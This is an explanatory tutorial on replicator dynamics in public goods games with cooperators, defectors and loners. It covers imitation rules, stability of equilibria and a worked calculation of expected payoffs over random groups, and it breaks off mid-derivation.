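# Replicator dynamics for public goods games with several strategies: how to find stable and cyclic population states

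## Public goods games, population shares and the replicator equation

A public goods game is a model of a group that produces something all its members can use. Each member decides whether to contribute to a common pool, the pool grows by some factor, and everyone gets an equal share, including those who contributed nothing. Economists and psychologists run the game with real money. Biologists use the same model for animals that hunt together and for yeast cells that release an enzyme that also benefits their neighbours.

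The replicator equation comes from evolutionary game theory, which studies whole populations rather than single decision-makers. It describes a large population in which a strategy's share grows while its payoff is above the population average and shrinks while its payoff is below it. Applied to a public goods game, the equation shows whether contributing can survive and whether the shares of contributors and free-riders settle down or keep rising and falling.

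### The game

*The Dynamics of Public Goods* (Hauert, Haiden and Sigmund, 2004) describes a typical laboratory version of the game. Six strangers who will not meet again get $10 each and may put some of it into a pool. The experimenter triples the pool and splits it evenly among all six. If everyone contributes the full $10, the pool grows from $60 to $180 and each player leaves with $30.

Each contributed dollar becomes three, and each of the six players receives fifty cents of that, so the contributor loses fifty cents while the other five gain $2.50 between them. A player who holds back the full $10 while the other five contribute theirs ends up with $35, and the others end up with $25 each. If all six hold back, each keeps $10. In experiments, many people contribute at first, but Hauert and colleagues report that contributions decline over repeated rounds and eventually stop.

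The general version has groups of N players and makes the contribution all or nothing. A cooperator pays c into the pool. A defector takes part and pays nothing. The pool grows by the multiplication factor r, and in a group with k cooperators the payoffs are

defector: rck/N

cooperator: rck/N − c

The game is a dilemma only if r lies between 1 and N, where the group earns most when everyone contributes but each member earns more by not contributing. If r is below 1, the pool shrinks and the group does better without it. If r is above N, each unit a player contributes returns r/N units to that player, which is more than one, so even a selfish player contributes. EvoLudo's *Public goods games*, part of an online tutorial, classes this case as by-product mutualism, because the benefit to the others is a side effect of self-interest.

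Within a mixed group, a defector earns c more than a cooperator. A cooperator who switched to defecting would gain only c(1 − r/N), because the pool would shrink and the switcher's own share of it would drop by rc/N. The worked example in the later sections has N = 5, r = 3 and c = 1, so the payoff gap within a group is 1 and the gain from switching is 0.4. In a very large population, the gain from switching is the relevant quantity.

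This standard game is linear, meaning that every extra contribution adds the same amount to the pool. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that a linear game in a group of N is equivalent to N − 1 two-person games, one with each co-player. In the worked example, a cooperator gives 0.6 to each of four others and loses 0.4 overall. This is equivalent to four two-person games, each a form of the prisoner's dilemma, in which the cooperator loses 0.1 to give the partner 0.6.

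### Population states and the triangle

Suppose now that groups of N individuals form repeatedly at random from a very large population. Only the fraction of individuals using each strategy then matters. The list of these fractions is the population state. The fractions sum to one, and the set of all possible states is the simplex.

For two strategies the simplex is a line segment, since the share x of cooperators fixes the share 1 − x of defectors. For three it is a triangle. In general, as Gokhale and Traulsen (2014), in *Evolutionary multiplayer games*, note, n strategies need n − 1 variables. The third strategy in the worked example is the loner, who stays out of the game for a fixed payoff σ = 1. With x, y and z for the shares of cooperators, defectors and loners, the triangle looks like this:

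```
                        L    everyone is a loner (z = 1)
                       / \
                      /   \
                     /     \
                    /       \
                   /    *    \
                  /           \
                 C --> --> --> D

   everyone cooperates         everyone defects
        (x = 1)                    (y = 1)
```

Each corner is a homogeneous state, in which everyone uses the same strategy. One strategy is missing along each side. A strategy's share at any point is the point's distance from the side opposite that strategy's corner, divided by the triangle's height. The star therefore marks a state with a third of the population using each strategy. As the population changes, its state traces a path through the triangle. The arrows along the bottom show which way the state moves when there are no loners.

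### The replicator equation

For a strategy i with share x_i, the equation is

x_i′ = x_i (P_i − P_avg)

The left side is the rate at which the share of strategy i changes. P_i is the strategy's expected payoff, which is the average its users earn over all the groups they could land in. P_avg is the average payoff across the population, with each strategy weighted by its share. The share therefore grows when P_i is above P_avg and shrinks when it is below. The factor x_i makes the change proportional to the number of people who already use the strategy. This fits a process of copying, because a rare strategy has few users to copy. If a strategy earns 0.5 more than the average, its share grows at a rate of 0.005 per unit of time when the share is 1%, and 0.2 when it is 40%.

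Under the replicator equation, the changes in all the shares add up to zero, so the state never leaves the simplex. A share that is zero stays zero, because players can't copy a strategy that nobody uses. Only mutation, in which a player switches strategy at random regardless of payoff, can bring it back. Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the dynamics, since it raises P_i and P_avg equally. The ratio of two shares, x_i/x_j, grows at the relative rate P_i − P_j, and working with this ratio is often the quickest way to solve the equation.

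The equation came out of biology. In 1973 John Maynard Smith and George Price defined an evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly one that a small group of deviants cannot invade. Their definition identifies states where a population might rest, but not how the population moves when it is in another state. Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, described that movement. They let the number of users of each strategy grow at a rate equal to that strategy's payoff. The total population then grows at the average payoff, and differentiating each strategy's share of the population gives the equation above. They had two mechanisms in mind: people or animals switch to whatever does well, and parents pass their strategy on to offspring. The later sections use the first, in the form of proportional imitation, which also leads to the replicator equation.

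The replicator equation got its name later than the equation itself, in a 1983 paper by Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund, according to *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003). They took the name from Richard Dawkins's term "replicator", which covers anything that produces copies of itself and comes in variants whose properties can affect the number of copies. *A Survey of Replicator Equations* (Sigmund, 1984) lists four fields in which researchers had independently arrived at such equations: population genetics, ecology, the chemistry of self-copying molecules and the study of animal behaviour. Geneticists had known a version since the 1930s.

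The replicator equation has shares that change smoothly, an idealisation that requires either an infinitely large population or interpreting x_i as an expected value. In a real population of M people, the shares change in jumps of 1/M, and chance can move them in the opposite direction to the one given by the equation.

### Cooperators and defectors alone

With only two strategies the equation has an exact solution. Whichever strategy a player uses, the N − 1 co-players include (N − 1)x cooperators on average, and EvoLudo draws the consequence: both types receive the same expected amount from others, so the return on one's own contribution settles which does better. A defector expects rc(N − 1)x/N. A cooperator expects the same amount minus c(1 − r/N). Since P_C − P_avg equals (1 − x)(P_C − P_D), the cooperators' share obeys

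x′ = −x(1 − x)c(1 − r/N)

When r is below N and both types are present, every factor after the minus sign is positive, so the share of cooperators falls toward zero from any mixed starting point.

In the worked example the equation becomes x′ = −0.4x(1 − x), so the ratio of cooperators to defectors shrinks as e^(−0.4t). For the cooperators' share to fall from 90% to 10%, this ratio must fall from 9 to 1/9, a factor of 81, which takes ln(81)/0.4, or about 11 units of time. The length of a unit in days or years depends on how often people reconsider what they do.

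| Time | Cooperators | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1.76 | 2.16 | 1.80 |
| 5.5 | 50% | 0.80 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 11 | 10% | −0.16 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

Defectors earn 0.4 more than cooperators in every row, so they take over. By the end they earn only 0.24, whereas cooperators earned 1.76 at the start. Growth under the replicator equation depends on relative payoff, so a strategy can spread even as it lowers everyone's payoff, including that of the players who use it.

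The result depends on r and on the pool being linear. At r = N the two types earn the same and their shares don't change; above N, cooperators earn more and take over. Hauert and McAvoy also let the multiplication factor change with the number of contributors, which allows two more outcomes. Suppose groups have five members and the factor rises in equal steps from 2 for a lone contributor to 5 when all contribute. By their formula, everyone ends up cooperating if cooperators start above 50% of the population, and defecting if they start below it. If the factor instead falls from 6 to 2, the population settles at a mixture with 12.5% cooperators. They argue that real public goods are almost never linear, which is a good reason to be cautious in applying the simple result. The linear game is still the natural baseline because the shape of its returns doesn't favor cooperation.

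### Equilibria and stability

An equilibrium is a state at which all the rates of change are zero. Every corner of the simplex is an equilibrium, because the whole population uses one strategy and there is no other to copy. At any other equilibrium, all the strategies present earn the same payoff.

Knowing that a state is an equilibrium does not tell us whether a population would ever be found there. A population of pure cooperators is an equilibrium of the two-strategy game, but one percent of defectors is enough to destroy it. Hofbauer and Sigmund therefore distinguish stable equilibria from attracting ones. An equilibrium is stable if a population that starts close enough to it stays close, and attracting if a population that starts close enough converges to it. An asymptotically stable equilibrium is both, so the population returns to it after any small disturbance.

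The usual test for stability uses eigenvalues. Very near an equilibrium, the equation is almost linear, and a small displacement grows or shrinks like e^(λt), where λ is the eigenvalue. With one variable, λ is the slope of the right-hand side at the equilibrium. For x′ = −0.4x(1 − x), the slope is −0.4 at x = 0, so a few cooperators among defectors dwindle. At x = 1 the slope is +0.4, so a few defectors among cooperators multiply, doubling about every 1.7 units of time while they are rare. An eigenvalue at a corner is therefore the invasion rate of a strategy that is rare there.

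In the triangle each equilibrium has two eigenvalues, because the state can move in two independent directions. Taylor and Jonker use the standard criterion that an equilibrium is asymptotically stable if both eigenvalues have negative real parts. If one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, the equilibrium is a saddle, which the state approaches from one direction and leaves in another. If the eigenvalues are a complex pair, the state spirals towards the equilibrium when their real part is negative and away from it when their real part is positive. If a real part is exactly zero, the test is inconclusive. The state may then follow a closed orbit, a loop that periodically returns the population to its starting state. An equilibrium surrounded by closed orbits is stable but not attracting, so a disturbed population stays near the equilibrium but does not return to it.

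### What a third strategy changes

With two strategies, the state moves along a line and cannot cycle. Wolfram Cloud's *Absence of Oscillations* gives the geometric reason. To oscillate, the state would have to pass through the same point in both directions, but the equation fixes one direction of movement for each point. So the cooperators' share can only rise towards an equilibrium, fall towards one, or stay where it is. This is also true with more complicated payoffs. Gokhale and Traulsen show that a two-strategy game in groups of N can have up to N − 1 interior equilibria, compared with one for a pairwise game, and the state still moves steadily from one towards the next.

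With three strategies, the population state moves in a two-dimensional triangle, so it can cycle. In rock-scissors-paper, each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one. Sigmund (2011) shows in *Introduction to Evolutionary Game Theory* that the product of the three shares in this game stays constant as the population evolves. The curves on which this product is constant are closed loops around the centre of the triangle, and every path follows one of them.

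A new strategy can also destabilize a previously stable state, and this doesn't require a cycle. In the two-strategy game, the population of defectors is asymptotically stable, with its single eigenvalue at −0.4. If we add loners to the worked example, a rare loner among defectors earns 1 while everyone else earns 0. The defectors' corner gains a second eigenvalue of +1 and becomes a saddle, which loners can invade but cooperators still cannot. A third strategy that earned less than the defectors in every state would instead die out and leave defection in place. The loner's payoff matters because it lies between the payoffs from universal defection (0) and universal cooperation (2). Hauert and colleagues find that, with this option available, cooperators, defectors and loners keep replacing one another in closed orbits.

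## Choosing the imitation rule

The replicator equation describes how a whole population changes without specifying how its members behave. To apply it to a public goods game, we need to find a plausible rule of individual behaviour that leads to the equation and to know how much the results would change if people followed a different rule.

The worked example uses proportional imitation. From time to time, a person compares payoffs with a random member of the population. If the other member earned more, the person copies that member's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs. Otherwise, the person keeps their current strategy.

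### From copying to the replicator equation

Suppose each person reconsiders once per unit of time, on average. A share x_j of those who reconsider use strategy j, and a share x_i of the people they meet use strategy i, so these meetings happen at the rate x_i x_j. Write [a]₊ for a number that equals a when a is positive and zero otherwise, and α for the constant of proportionality. The flows between the two strategies are then

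from j to i: α x_i x_j [P_i − P_j]₊

from i to j: α x_i x_j [P_j − P_i]₊

At least one of them is always zero, because people only copy upwards. Subtracting the reverse flow leaves α x_i x_j (P_i − P_j), which is positive if i earns more and negative if j does. Summing over all strategies j gives

x_i′ = α x_i Σ_j x_j (P_i − P_j) = α x_i (P_i − P_avg)

The last step holds because the shares x_j sum to one and the products x_j P_j sum to P_avg. *Oscillations in Optional Public Good Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2001) derives the equation for the game with loners from the same sum over pairs.

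We can check this with three strategies that have shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and payoffs 2, 3 and 1, with α = 1. Strategy 2 gains 0.5 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.15 from strategy 1 and 0.2 × 0.3 × 2 = 0.12 from strategy 3, or 0.27 in total. The average payoff is 2.1, so the replicator equation also gives 0.3 × (3 − 2.1) = 0.27. Strategy 1 loses 0.15 to strategy 2 and gains 0.10 from strategy 3, for a net change of −0.05, and strategy 3 loses 0.22 in total.

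The constant α has an upper limit because a probability cannot exceed one. In the worked example, the highest possible payoff is 2.4, for a defector among four cooperators, and the lowest is −0.4, for a cooperator among four defectors. The largest possible difference is 2.8, so α can be at most 1/2.8. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024) point out in the textbook chapter *Mean Dynamics* that this factor changes how fast the population moves along its path but not the path itself. Without loners, cooperators fell from 90% to 10% of the population in 11 units of time when α was 1. With α = 1/2.8, the same fall takes about 31 revisions per person.

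### Schlag's argument for proportional imitation

The main argument for this rule comes from Schlag's *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, a 1996 working paper that became a 1998 article in the *Journal of Economic Theory*. Schlag considers people who choose repeatedly among actions with uncertain payoffs. They know the lowest and highest possible payoffs but not the odds. After each round, a person sees what one other person did and earned, and remembers nothing from earlier rounds. Schlag looks for rules that never lower a person's expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the odds are.

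Few rules reliably move people toward the action with the higher expected payoff when they see only single results. Such a rule must only imitate, because an action that neither the person nor the one they observe has just used might be the worst one available. Suppose two people with different actions observe each other after earning u and v. Schlag proves that the probability that the person with u switches, minus the probability that the person with v switches, must equal a constant times v − u. Only a linear difference is certain to favor, on average, the action with the higher expected payoff.

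Copying whoever earned more can spread the action with the lower expected payoff. In a numerical version of Schlag's counterexample, a safe action always yields 1, while a risky action yields 10 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise, for an expected payoff of 4. When users of the two actions compare results, the safe action has the higher payoff 60% of the time, so it spreads. Under proportional imitation with α = 1/10, a user of the safe action switches with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 and a user of the risky action switches with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the risky action spreads.

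Schlag finds that, of the several rules that pass, those with the largest possible constant raise expected payoffs fastest. Among these, proportional imitation is the only rule under which nobody copies a person who earned less, and it also involves the least switching.

The argument assumes that A is as likely to observe B as B is to observe A. In a public goods game, its guarantee covers only what a person can expect from switching while the others stay as they are. Schlag's result is a good reason for an individual to imitate in this way, but it doesn't imply that the population benefits. When defectors take over the two-strategy game, everyone ends up earning less.

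### From random copying to a differential equation

The flows above are averages, but in a population of M people, each revision has a random outcome. *Coevolutionary Dynamics* (Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert, 2005) derives the effect of this randomness for large M. For two strategies, let T⁺ be the probability that a revision adds one user to the strategy with share x, and T⁻ the probability that it removes one. With M revisions per unit of time, the share changes at the rate T⁺ − T⁻ plus random noise of size √((T⁺ + T⁻)/M). As M grows, the noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, leaving the differential equation x′ = T⁺ − T⁻.

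Traulsen and colleagues use a slightly different rule, in which a person copies another with probability

1/2 + (w/2) × (payoff difference)/(largest possible difference)

Here w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of selection. People sometimes copy someone who earned less, but the halves cancel when we subtract T⁻ from T⁺, and the limit is again the replicator equation. In the worked example, with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors and w = 1, the cooperators' share falls by about 0.036 per unit of time. The noise over that time is about 0.05 in a population of 100 and 0.005 in a population of 10,000. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, note that the procedure also works for more than two strategies.

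The approximation holds over a limited time. Schlag proves that for any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population will very probably end up close to the state the equation predicts. More rounds may require a larger population.

### When people see only one round

The derivation compared expected payoffs, but a player observes only what they earned in one round with one group, and perhaps what somebody else earned in another. Under proportional imitation, comparing these single-round payoffs gives the same equation. If a user of strategy j earned u and a user of strategy i earned v, the user of j copies with probability α[v − u]₊, and in the reverse meeting the user of i copies with probability α[u − v]₊. The first probability minus the second is α(v − u), whichever player earned more. The mean of this difference over all the groups they could have played in is α(P_i − P_j), as before.

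*Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives an elementary proof of this for games in groups of any size. Izquierdo and colleagues obtain the replicator equation from two further rules, again with either kind of payoff. In one, people copy with a probability that rises linearly with the other person's payoff, regardless of their own. In the other, the probability falls linearly with their own payoff, regardless of the other person's.

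If people copy whoever earned more, the difference between the two switching probabilities is +1 or −1, however large the gain. The direction of change then depends on how often a strategy earns more, not on how much more it earns, and this can reverse it. In the worked example with 40% cooperators, 60% defectors and only a handful of loners, a defector with k cooperators among the four co-players earns 0.6k. This averages 0.96, which is less than the loner's 1, but 52% of the time a defector meets at least two cooperators and earns 1.2 or more. Loners therefore gain from defectors under proportional imitation, while defectors gain from loners if people copy whoever earned more.

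Such a shift can change where the population ends up. Izquierdo and colleagues study a two-person game in which each player earns 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. Under the replicator equation, B takes over if its initial share is above 1/3. When people copy whoever earned more in a single round, the threshold rises to about 38%. A population that starts with 35% choosing B therefore ends up all B under the replicator equation but all A when people imitate this way.

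The Fermi rule, which takes its name from a function in statistical physics, replaces the sharp threshold with an S-shaped curve. A person who earned u copies one who earned v with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(v − u)))

The parameter β measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they copy half the time regardless of payoffs, and at very high β they copy almost anyone who earned more. Subtracting the probability of copying in the opposite direction gives tanh(β(v − u)/2), a curve that is nearly straight around zero and flattens out at −1 and +1. Large payoff differences therefore have a less than proportional effect, and averaging over rounds again gives something other than the difference of expected payoffs. In the example with 40% cooperators, loners gain from defectors at β = 10 and defectors gain from loners at β = 20. *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*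 (2010) likewise reports that the Fermi rule does not reproduce the replicator equation in the large-population limit, although it becomes linear when selection is weak. The replicator equation, with its rates of change multiplied by β/2, is therefore a good approximation when β is small.

### Whom people observe

So far people have observed a random member of the whole population. If they compare themselves only with members of their own group, defectors always look better, by the full contribution c. With random groups and no loners, proportional imitation then gives

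x′ = −α c x(1 − x)

where comparison across the population gave −α c x(1 − x)(1 − r/N). In the worked example, defectors take over two and a half times as fast. More seriously, r has disappeared from the equation. Even when r is above N, where cooperators take over if people look across the population, contributing dies out among people who look only at their own group.

The same problem arises in the game with loners even though r is below N. When most people stay out, the remaining players form small groups. In pairs with r = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each and two defectors earn nothing, while in a mixed pair the defector earns 1.5 and the cooperator 0.5. If pairs form at random from equal numbers of both types, cooperators average 1.25 and defectors 0.75, although the defector earns more in every mixed pair. Hauert and colleagues identify this as Simpson's paradox, in which the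 result of a comparison within every group reverses when the comparison is made across groups. Cooperators can recover among loners only if people compare payoffs across groups. A loner has no group, so a model with comparison inside groups also needs an assumption about who observes loners and whom loners observe.

Whom people observe can matter more than the rule they use to copy. In *Imitation*, Apesteguia, Huck and Oechssler (2003) analysed several models of imitation, tested them in the laboratory, and concluded that whom people imitate is more important than how. Their 2007 journal version is more cautious and attributes the models' different predictions mainly, rather than wholly, to what people can observe in each model.

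The number of people each person observes also matters. According to *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022), the usual rules for copying after a single meeting ensure that a strategy with a higher payoff has a higher growth rate per user. This can fail if people meet several others before choosing one to copy, but it doesn't have to. In *Which one should I imitate?*, Schlag finds that the best rule for a person who observes two others is a variant of proportional imitation. In large populations, this variant leads to one of a class of dynamics that Hofbauer and Sigmund report follow the same paths as the replicator equation at a different speed.

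### The alternatives as equations

The rules are easier to compare when people know expected payoffs, for instance because they play many rounds between revisions. In the table, L_i is the share of the population that earns less than users of strategy i, and H_i is the share that earns more. The number b_i is 1 for the strategy with the highest payoff and 0 for the others. The last column gives the number of revisions per person needed for cooperators to fall from 90% to 10% in the worked example without loners, with α = 1/2.8.

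| Rule | Change in the share x_i | Equilibria | Revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional imitation | x_i′ = αx_i(P_i − P_avg) | All corners, and mixtures with equal payoffs | 31 |
| Copy if better | x_i′ = x_i(L_i − H_i) | Same as above | 4.4 |
| Fermi rule | x_i′ = x_i Σ_j x_j tanh(β(P_i − P_j)/2) | Same as above | 22 (β = 1) |
| Best reply | x_i′ = b_i − x_i | Only states where nobody gains by switching | 2.2 |
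| Proportional imitation in discrete rounds | new x_i = x_i + αx_i(P_i − P_avg) | Same as proportional imitation | 31 |

Under copy-if-better, a strategy grows if its payoff is above the population's median, whereas the replicator equation compares it with the mean. With shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and payoffs 2, 3 and 1, strategy 1 shrinks under both rules. If the payoff of strategy 3 falls from 1 to 0, the mean drops to 1.9, so strategy 1 grows under the replicator equation. It still shrinks under copy-if-better, because the payoff ranking hasn't changed. The copy-if-better equation is also discontinuous where two payoffs change order, so eigenvalues are of little use at a mixed equilibrium.

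Copy-if-better and the Fermi rule have the same equilibria as the replicator equation when players compare expected payoffs. Both rules are payoff-monotonic, meaning that of any two strategies, the one with the higher payoff has the higher growth rate per user. At an equilibrium, every strategy present has a growth rate of zero, so they must all earn the same payoff. If players instead compare payoffs from a single round, both rules can move the mixed equilibria, as in the two-person game.

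Much of the stability analysis also holds under other imitation rules. At the all-defector corner of the worked example, the replicator equation gives invasion rates of −0.4 for cooperators and +1 for loners. These become −0.20 and +0.46 under the Fermi rule with β = 1, and −1 and +1 under copy-if-better. The signs are the same, so under all three rules loners can invade and cooperators cannot. At an equilibrium where all strategies are present, a smooth payoff-monotonic rule multiplies the replicator equation's eigenvalues by a positive constant. If their real parts are zero, as they are at the centre of closed orbits, the eigenvalues do not determine whether the equilibrium is stable, and the loner game's cycles can depend on the rule.

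Nonlinear rules can also let poor strategies survive. A strategy that earns less than one other strategy in every state dies out under any payoff-monotonic rule, which is why cooperators disappear under every rule in the table when there are no loners. But a strategy may instead earn less than a fixed mixture of the others in every state, even though no single strategy always beats it. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that such a strategy can survive under essentially every nonlinear rule based on payoff differences.

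Unlike the other rules, best reply involves no imitation. Players who revise their strategy know the population state and choose whatever earns most against it, even if nobody currently uses it. The state moves in a straight line toward one corner until a different strategy becomes best. Under this rule, a population of cooperators is no longer an equilibrium, because the first player to revise would defect. A population of defectors is no longer an equilibrium either if players can stay out of the game. The all-loner corner remains an equilibrium, because a single player who joins the game finds no partners and earns the same as a loner.

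In the discrete version, everyone reconsiders at once after each round. When cooperators are at 90% in the two-strategy example, one round takes them to 88.7%, so steps are small and the continuous equation is accurate. Larger steps can overshoot an equilibrium, and even small ones land slightly outside a closed orbit. A model of biological reproduction may need another version. Traulsen and colleagues show that if individuals reproduce in proportion to a baseline plus their payoff, the large-population limit is the replicator equation divided by the average of that sum. For a single population, dividing by this average changes the speed but not the equilibria.

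### Matching the rule to the situation

The choice of imitation rule should start from what people can see. If they learn the size of one random other person's latest payoff, proportional imitation is the natural assumption, and the replicator equation follows. If they can tell only who did better, and not by how much, the modeller needs a rule based on rank, of the kind that *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (2019) analyses. Schlag shows that if people know expected payoffs, the best imitation rule for an individual is to copy whoever does better. If they know the whole population state, the recommended rule is best reply. If they see only their own group, the equation has to reflect this limit, whichever copying rule they use.

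The Fermi rule suits people who sometimes copy a worse strategy by mistake, and its parameter β controls how often they do so. Results at high β can differ from those at low β, so a modeller needs to estimate β from data, or at least find a plausible range. A modeller who has no data on β and wants only the equilibria and the signs of the invasion rates can use the replicator equation, provided that people respond to expected payoffs.

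Claims about cycles, speed or which of two stable states the population reaches need more care. Izquierdo and colleagues applied a range of sensible imitation rules to the same two-person game from the same starting point, and some populations went to all A and others to all B. They advise against general statements about evolution that rest on the replicator equation alone. One can check such claims by repeating the calculation with copy-if-better and with the Fermi rule at several values of β, using single-round payoffs if those are what people would see. The loner game calculations below use proportional imitation, with each person observing a random member of the whole population.

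## Computing expected payoffs over random groups

With only cooperators and defectors, one line of algebra gave the expected payoffs for the replicator equation. Loners complicate the calculation because they change how many people share the pool. In other games, the effect of fines, risks or thresholds depends on exactly who else is in the group.

For all of these games, we can compute expected payoffs by summing over every possible group, which a computer can do almost instantly. In many common cases, the sum simplifies to a short formula that is easier to analyse.

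### The rules of the game with loners

Hauert and colleagues (2001) take the idea of optional participation from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who described hunters who can either join a stag hunt or catch a hare alone. In the model, N people drawn at random from a large population are invited to a public goods game. Loners decline and earn σ. The remaining S people play and share the pool only among themselves. If m of them cooperate, each defector earns rcm/S and each cooperator earns rcm/S − c. If only one person accepts, no game takes place and that person also earns σ.

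The loner's payoff σ must lie between 0 and (r − 1)c. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002) stress in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* that players choose their strategies before the groups form. Players therefore cannot base their decision to join or contribute on who else is in the group.

The factor r is the same in every group, but a cooperator gets back more of its own contribution in a smaller group. With r = 3 and c = 1, a cooperator gets back 1.5 in a pair, 1 in a group of three and 0.6 in a group of five.

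### The general procedure

A strategy's expected payoff is what a player using it, the focal player, earns on average when the N − 1 co-players are drawn independently from the population. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each possible combination of co-players by the focal player's payoff in that group, then add up the results.

If k_1 co-players use strategy 1, k_2 use strategy 2 and so on, with the numbers adding up to N − 1, the probability of that combination is

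[(N − 1)!/(k_1! k_2! … k_n!)] × x_1^(k_1) × x_2^(k_2) × … × x_n^(k_n)

This is the multinomial distribution. The fraction counts the orders in which one could draw these co-players, and the remaining factors give the probability of each order. Writing π_i for what the focal player earns in a particular group, we get

P_i = Σ (probability of the combination) × π_i(k_1, …, k_n)

*On the expected number of equilibria in a multi-player multi-strategy evolutionary game* (Duong and Han, 2014) gives this formula for any number of players and strategies. With three strategies, it becomes a double sum over the numbers of cooperators and defectors, because the third type fills the remaining places. *Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (2022) gives this double sum.

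The formula uses only the number of co-players of each type, but in some games their positions matter too. Gokhale and Traulsen (2010), in *Evolutionary games in the multiverse*, give the example of lionesses that hunt together. Some drive the prey from the flanks while others lie in ambush, and they succeed more often when each has her preferred position. If groups form at random, one can average the payoff over all arrangements of the same co-players and use that average in the sum. This does not work in a structured population, where some arrangements are more likely than others. In a finite population, the probabilities also change slightly because the co-players are drawn without replacement.

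With n strategies, the other N − 1 members of a group can form (N + n − 2)!/[(N − 1)!(n − 1)!] combinations. Groups of five give 15 combinations with three strategies and 35 with four, compared with 81 and 256 if we counted every order separately. Even groups of twenty with four strategies give only 1,540.

Take the worked example in the state x = 0.2, y = 0.3, z = 0.5. One possible set of co-players is two cooperators, one defector and one loner. There are 12 orders in which to draw them, each with probability 0.2² × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.006, so the combination has probability 0.072. A focal defector would play in a group of four with two cooperators and earn 3 × 2/4 = 1.5. A focal cooperator with the same co-players would be the third cooperator and earn 3 × 3/4 − 1 = 1.25. The full list is:

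| Cooperators | Defectors | Loners | Probability | Focal defector earns | Focal cooperator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.1000 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.1500 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.0600 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.1800 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.1350 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.0160 | 2.25 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.0720 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.1080 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
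| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0.0540 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.0016 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.0096 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.0216 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.0216 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.0081 | 0 | −0.4 |

Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives P_C = 0.835 and P_D = 0.7975. Loners earn 1, so the population average is 0.2 × 0.835 + 0.3 × 0.7975 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.90625. Under the replicator equation, the cooperators' share changes at a rate of 0.2 × (0.835 − 0.90625) ≈ −0.014, the defectors' at −0.033 and the loners' at +0.047. Cooperators earn more than defectors here, but their share falls because loners earn more than both.

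### When average numbers are enough

A payoff is linear in the co-players if each additional co-player of a given type changes it by the same amount, whoever else is in the group. We can then calculate the expected payoff without listing the possible combinations of co-players. On average, (N − 1)x_i of the N − 1 co-players use strategy i, and substituting these averages into the payoff formula gives the exact expected payoff.

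In their 2004 paper, Hauert and colleagues apply this shortcut to a compulsory game with punishment. After the contributions, players may fine the defectors in their group. Each fine costs the defector β and the punisher γ. There are four strategies, since both contributors and defectors can choose to punish. Consider N = 5, r = 1.5, c = 4, β = 2 and γ = 1, in a population with 40% contributors who punish, 30% contributors who don't, and 30% defectors who don't. The calculation is then:

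- Everyone expects 1.5 × 4 × 4 × 0.7/5 = 3.36 from the contributions of others.
- Contributing costs 4 × (1 − 1.5/5) = 2.8 net of the contributor's own return, so a contributor who doesn't punish expects 0.56.
- A punisher meets 4 × 0.3 = 1.2 defectors on average and pays 1.2 to fine them, which leaves −0.64.
- A defector meets 4 × 0.4 = 1.6 punishers and pays 3.2 in fines, which leaves 0.16.

This replaces a sum over 35 combinations.

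We can also save work by averaging the difference in payoffs between two strategies. The co-players have the same distribution whatever the focal player does, so we can calculate the focal player's gain from switching in each possible group and then average the results. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) base their analysis of two-strategy games on these gains in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games*. In the compulsory linear game, switching to cooperation changes the payoff by the same amount in every group (−0.4 in the worked example), so we don't need to average.

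### Deriving the loner game's payoffs

In the loner game, the number of loners determines how many people share the pool, so payoffs are nonlinear in that number. Once the group size is known, payoffs are linear in the number of cooperators, so Hauert and colleagues find the expected payoff for each group size and then average over the sizes. The derivation below sets c = 1.

Suppose the focal player accepts the invitation. Each co-player accepts with probability 1 − z, so the probability of a group of size S is

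p_S = [(N − 1)!/((S − 1)!(N − S)!)] (1 − z)^(S−1) z^(N−S)

Among the people who accept, a fraction f = x/(x + y) are cooperators. The focal player's S − 1 partners thus include f(S − 1) cooperators on average, and a focal defector expects

rf(S − 1)/S = rf(1 − 1/S)

To average this over group sizes, we need the mean of 1/S. The binomial coefficient in p_S, divided by S, equals the number of ways to choose S people from N, divided by N. This turns the sum into the binomial probabilities for N draws with only the case S = 0 missing. Those probabilities add up to 1 − z^N, so

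mean of 1/S = (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z))

For S = 1, the expression rf(1 − 1/S) is zero, but under the rules a lone participant earns σ. We therefore have to add σ times the probability that all the co-players are loners:

P_D = σz^(N−1) + [rx/(1 − z)] × [1 − (1 − z^N)/(N(1 − z))]

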